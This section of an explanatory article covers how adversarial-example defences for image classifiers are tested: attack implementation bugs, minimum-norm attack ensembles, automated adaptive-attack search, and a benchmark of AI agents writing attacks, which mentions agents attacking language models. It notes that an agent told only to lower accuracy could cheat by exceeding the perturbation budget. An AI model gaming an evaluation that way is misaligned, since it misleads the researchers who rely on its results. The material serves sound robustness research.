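An attack can also pass the test and still give a wrong result. EMPIR's original attack scored perfectly on the test, but it pushed each image away from the class that EMPIR predicted instead of the true class. If EMPIR had already misclassified an image, the attack could correct the mistake and raise the measured accuracy. The test can't detect this error, because the two-class network always classifies the unaltered image correctly. Tramèr and colleagues had attributed the wrong result to the lack of a strong attack that targeted all the members together, and both faults may have contributed.

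Tramèr and colleagues' attack on MI outperformed the original but did not reach 95%. MI's true accuracy is therefore probably below the 43.9% they measured, as they suspected.

Defences that combine outputs in unusual ways need their own version of the test. For a defence based on error-correcting codes, Zimmermann and colleagues had to train an ensemble of new output layers.

### When the attack has a bug

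The first published attack on the multi-resolution self-ensemble, in November 2024, seemed to reduce its accuracy almost to zero. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's two designers, could not reproduce the result with his own code. He found the reason in the attackers' code and describes it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025).

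The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Within each round, PGD correctly kept every colour value within 8 levels of the starting image, but after the first round that image was the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. The largest change from the original therefore grew to about 15.8 levels after two rounds, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four, and it could reach 160 after 20. In an example that Fort shows, the largest change is 83 levels, and the damage is obvious.

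The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024, and their corrected attacks left the defence with 14% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Fort measured more than 20% with his own correctly bounded attack. He calls that figure preliminary, and it comes from a stronger version of the defence that uses all 54 layers of the network, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks within the budget change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of classes to choose from. Most agreed with the model, seeing a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. If this were common, some of the model's apparent errors under attack would not be errors. But two images are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found meaningful changes in only some of their adversarial images.

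To prevent such bugs, Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images to disk and check them with a separate script that loads the original images and the original defence. The script compares each altered image with its original, so a mistake in the attack about where a round starts can't affect the check.

Bugs can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a bug in the evaluation code of a defence from a leading security conference. Changing one line reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

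### Minimum-norm attack ensembles

AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget, ε. Scionis and colleagues instead use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. These results give the robust accuracy at every ε, which is the share of images that need a change larger than ε.

No single attack is best on every image, so Scionis and colleagues run a pool of them and keep the smallest successful change for each image. They call the resulting accuracy curve the attack frontier. In this example with four images and two attacks, the changes are in levels out of 255:

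| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 75% |
| Attack B | 5 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 75% |
| Frontier | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 50% |

They score each attack by how close its curve comes to the frontier. In the example, the frontier reaches zero accuracy at 6 levels, so any larger change counts as 6. An attack that never succeeded would then average 6, while attack A averages 4.75 and the frontier 4.25. Attack A therefore lowers the average by 1.25 out of a possible 1.75, which gives it a score of 0.71. Attack B scores 0.57.

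Running the whole pool takes too long for routine use. Scionis and colleagues build smaller ensembles by repeatedly giving more queries (forward or backward passes through the model) to whichever attack raises the average score most per added query. They tested the ensembles on 13 defences they had not used to choose the attacks. For L2 changes, an ensemble with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of the 13. For L-infinity changes, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on up to ten.

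When Scionis and colleagues varied the perturbation limit ε under the L2 norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. They propose ranking each defence across the whole range of ε, by how far its accuracy falls below the best that any defence reaches at each value.

The attack frontier is only as reliable as the attacks used to compute it. Minimum-norm attacks usually follow gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could defeat all of them and make the frontier too high. The attack ensembles are also fixed in advance, so although they can replace AutoAttack as a minimum test, they can't replace an attack designed for the defence.

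### How far can testing be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks needed only the right combination of well-known techniques. A computer can search for such combinations, although they held that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a tool that searches for adaptive attacks automatically. It first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack, by removing layers or replacing them with smooth approximations. It then tries many attacks, losses and settings on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the sample and repeats. After choosing an attack, it looks for another that works on the images the first one missed. On ten of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and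 did about as well or slightly better on the rest. Yao and colleagues say that it automates only part of the work, since people still have to invent the techniques it combines.

AI agents can also read a defence's code and write new attack code for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they do this. The researchers narrowed more than 600,000 papers to 46 on defences whose code they could still run, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. The agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

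In the final version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues report these success rates:

| Agent | Course exercises | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| All agents together | 87% | 37% |

Even a perfect agent could not reach 100%, because several of the 51 defences are forms of adversarial training, which can keep more than half their clean accuracy under any known attack. The criterion is strict for other defences too. Tramèr and colleagues measured 43.9% accuracy for MI under attack, which would just miss the criterion because half of MI's clean accuracy is 42.1%.

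Many of the agents' failures had little to do with adversarial examples. In the earlier version of the paper, the best agent on real code, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got only 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. Giving the agents a paper that explained how to break the defence did not help much.

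The agents broke three implementations of MI, lowering one from 90.0% accuracy to 32.5%. This is below the 43.9% that Tramèr and colleagues reached, but Carlini and colleagues warn that these implementations may have poor settings or leave parts out, so such results don't count as definitive breaks. The agents failed against EMPIR, the multi-resolution self-ensemble and error-correcting codes, all ensembles that people had already broken. Their best attacks lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.7% on the self-ensemble and from 89.0% to 62.9% on error-correcting codes.

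These scores are from 2025, and AI agents have become much better at programming since then. No scores for 2026 models seem to be public, and the benchmark's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Related work suggests that today's agents would do far better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mainly by recombining ideas from those methods.

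The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated therefore looks too strong. A separate checking script matters even more when an agent is told only to lower accuracy, because the easiest way to lower it is to exceed the perturbation budget.
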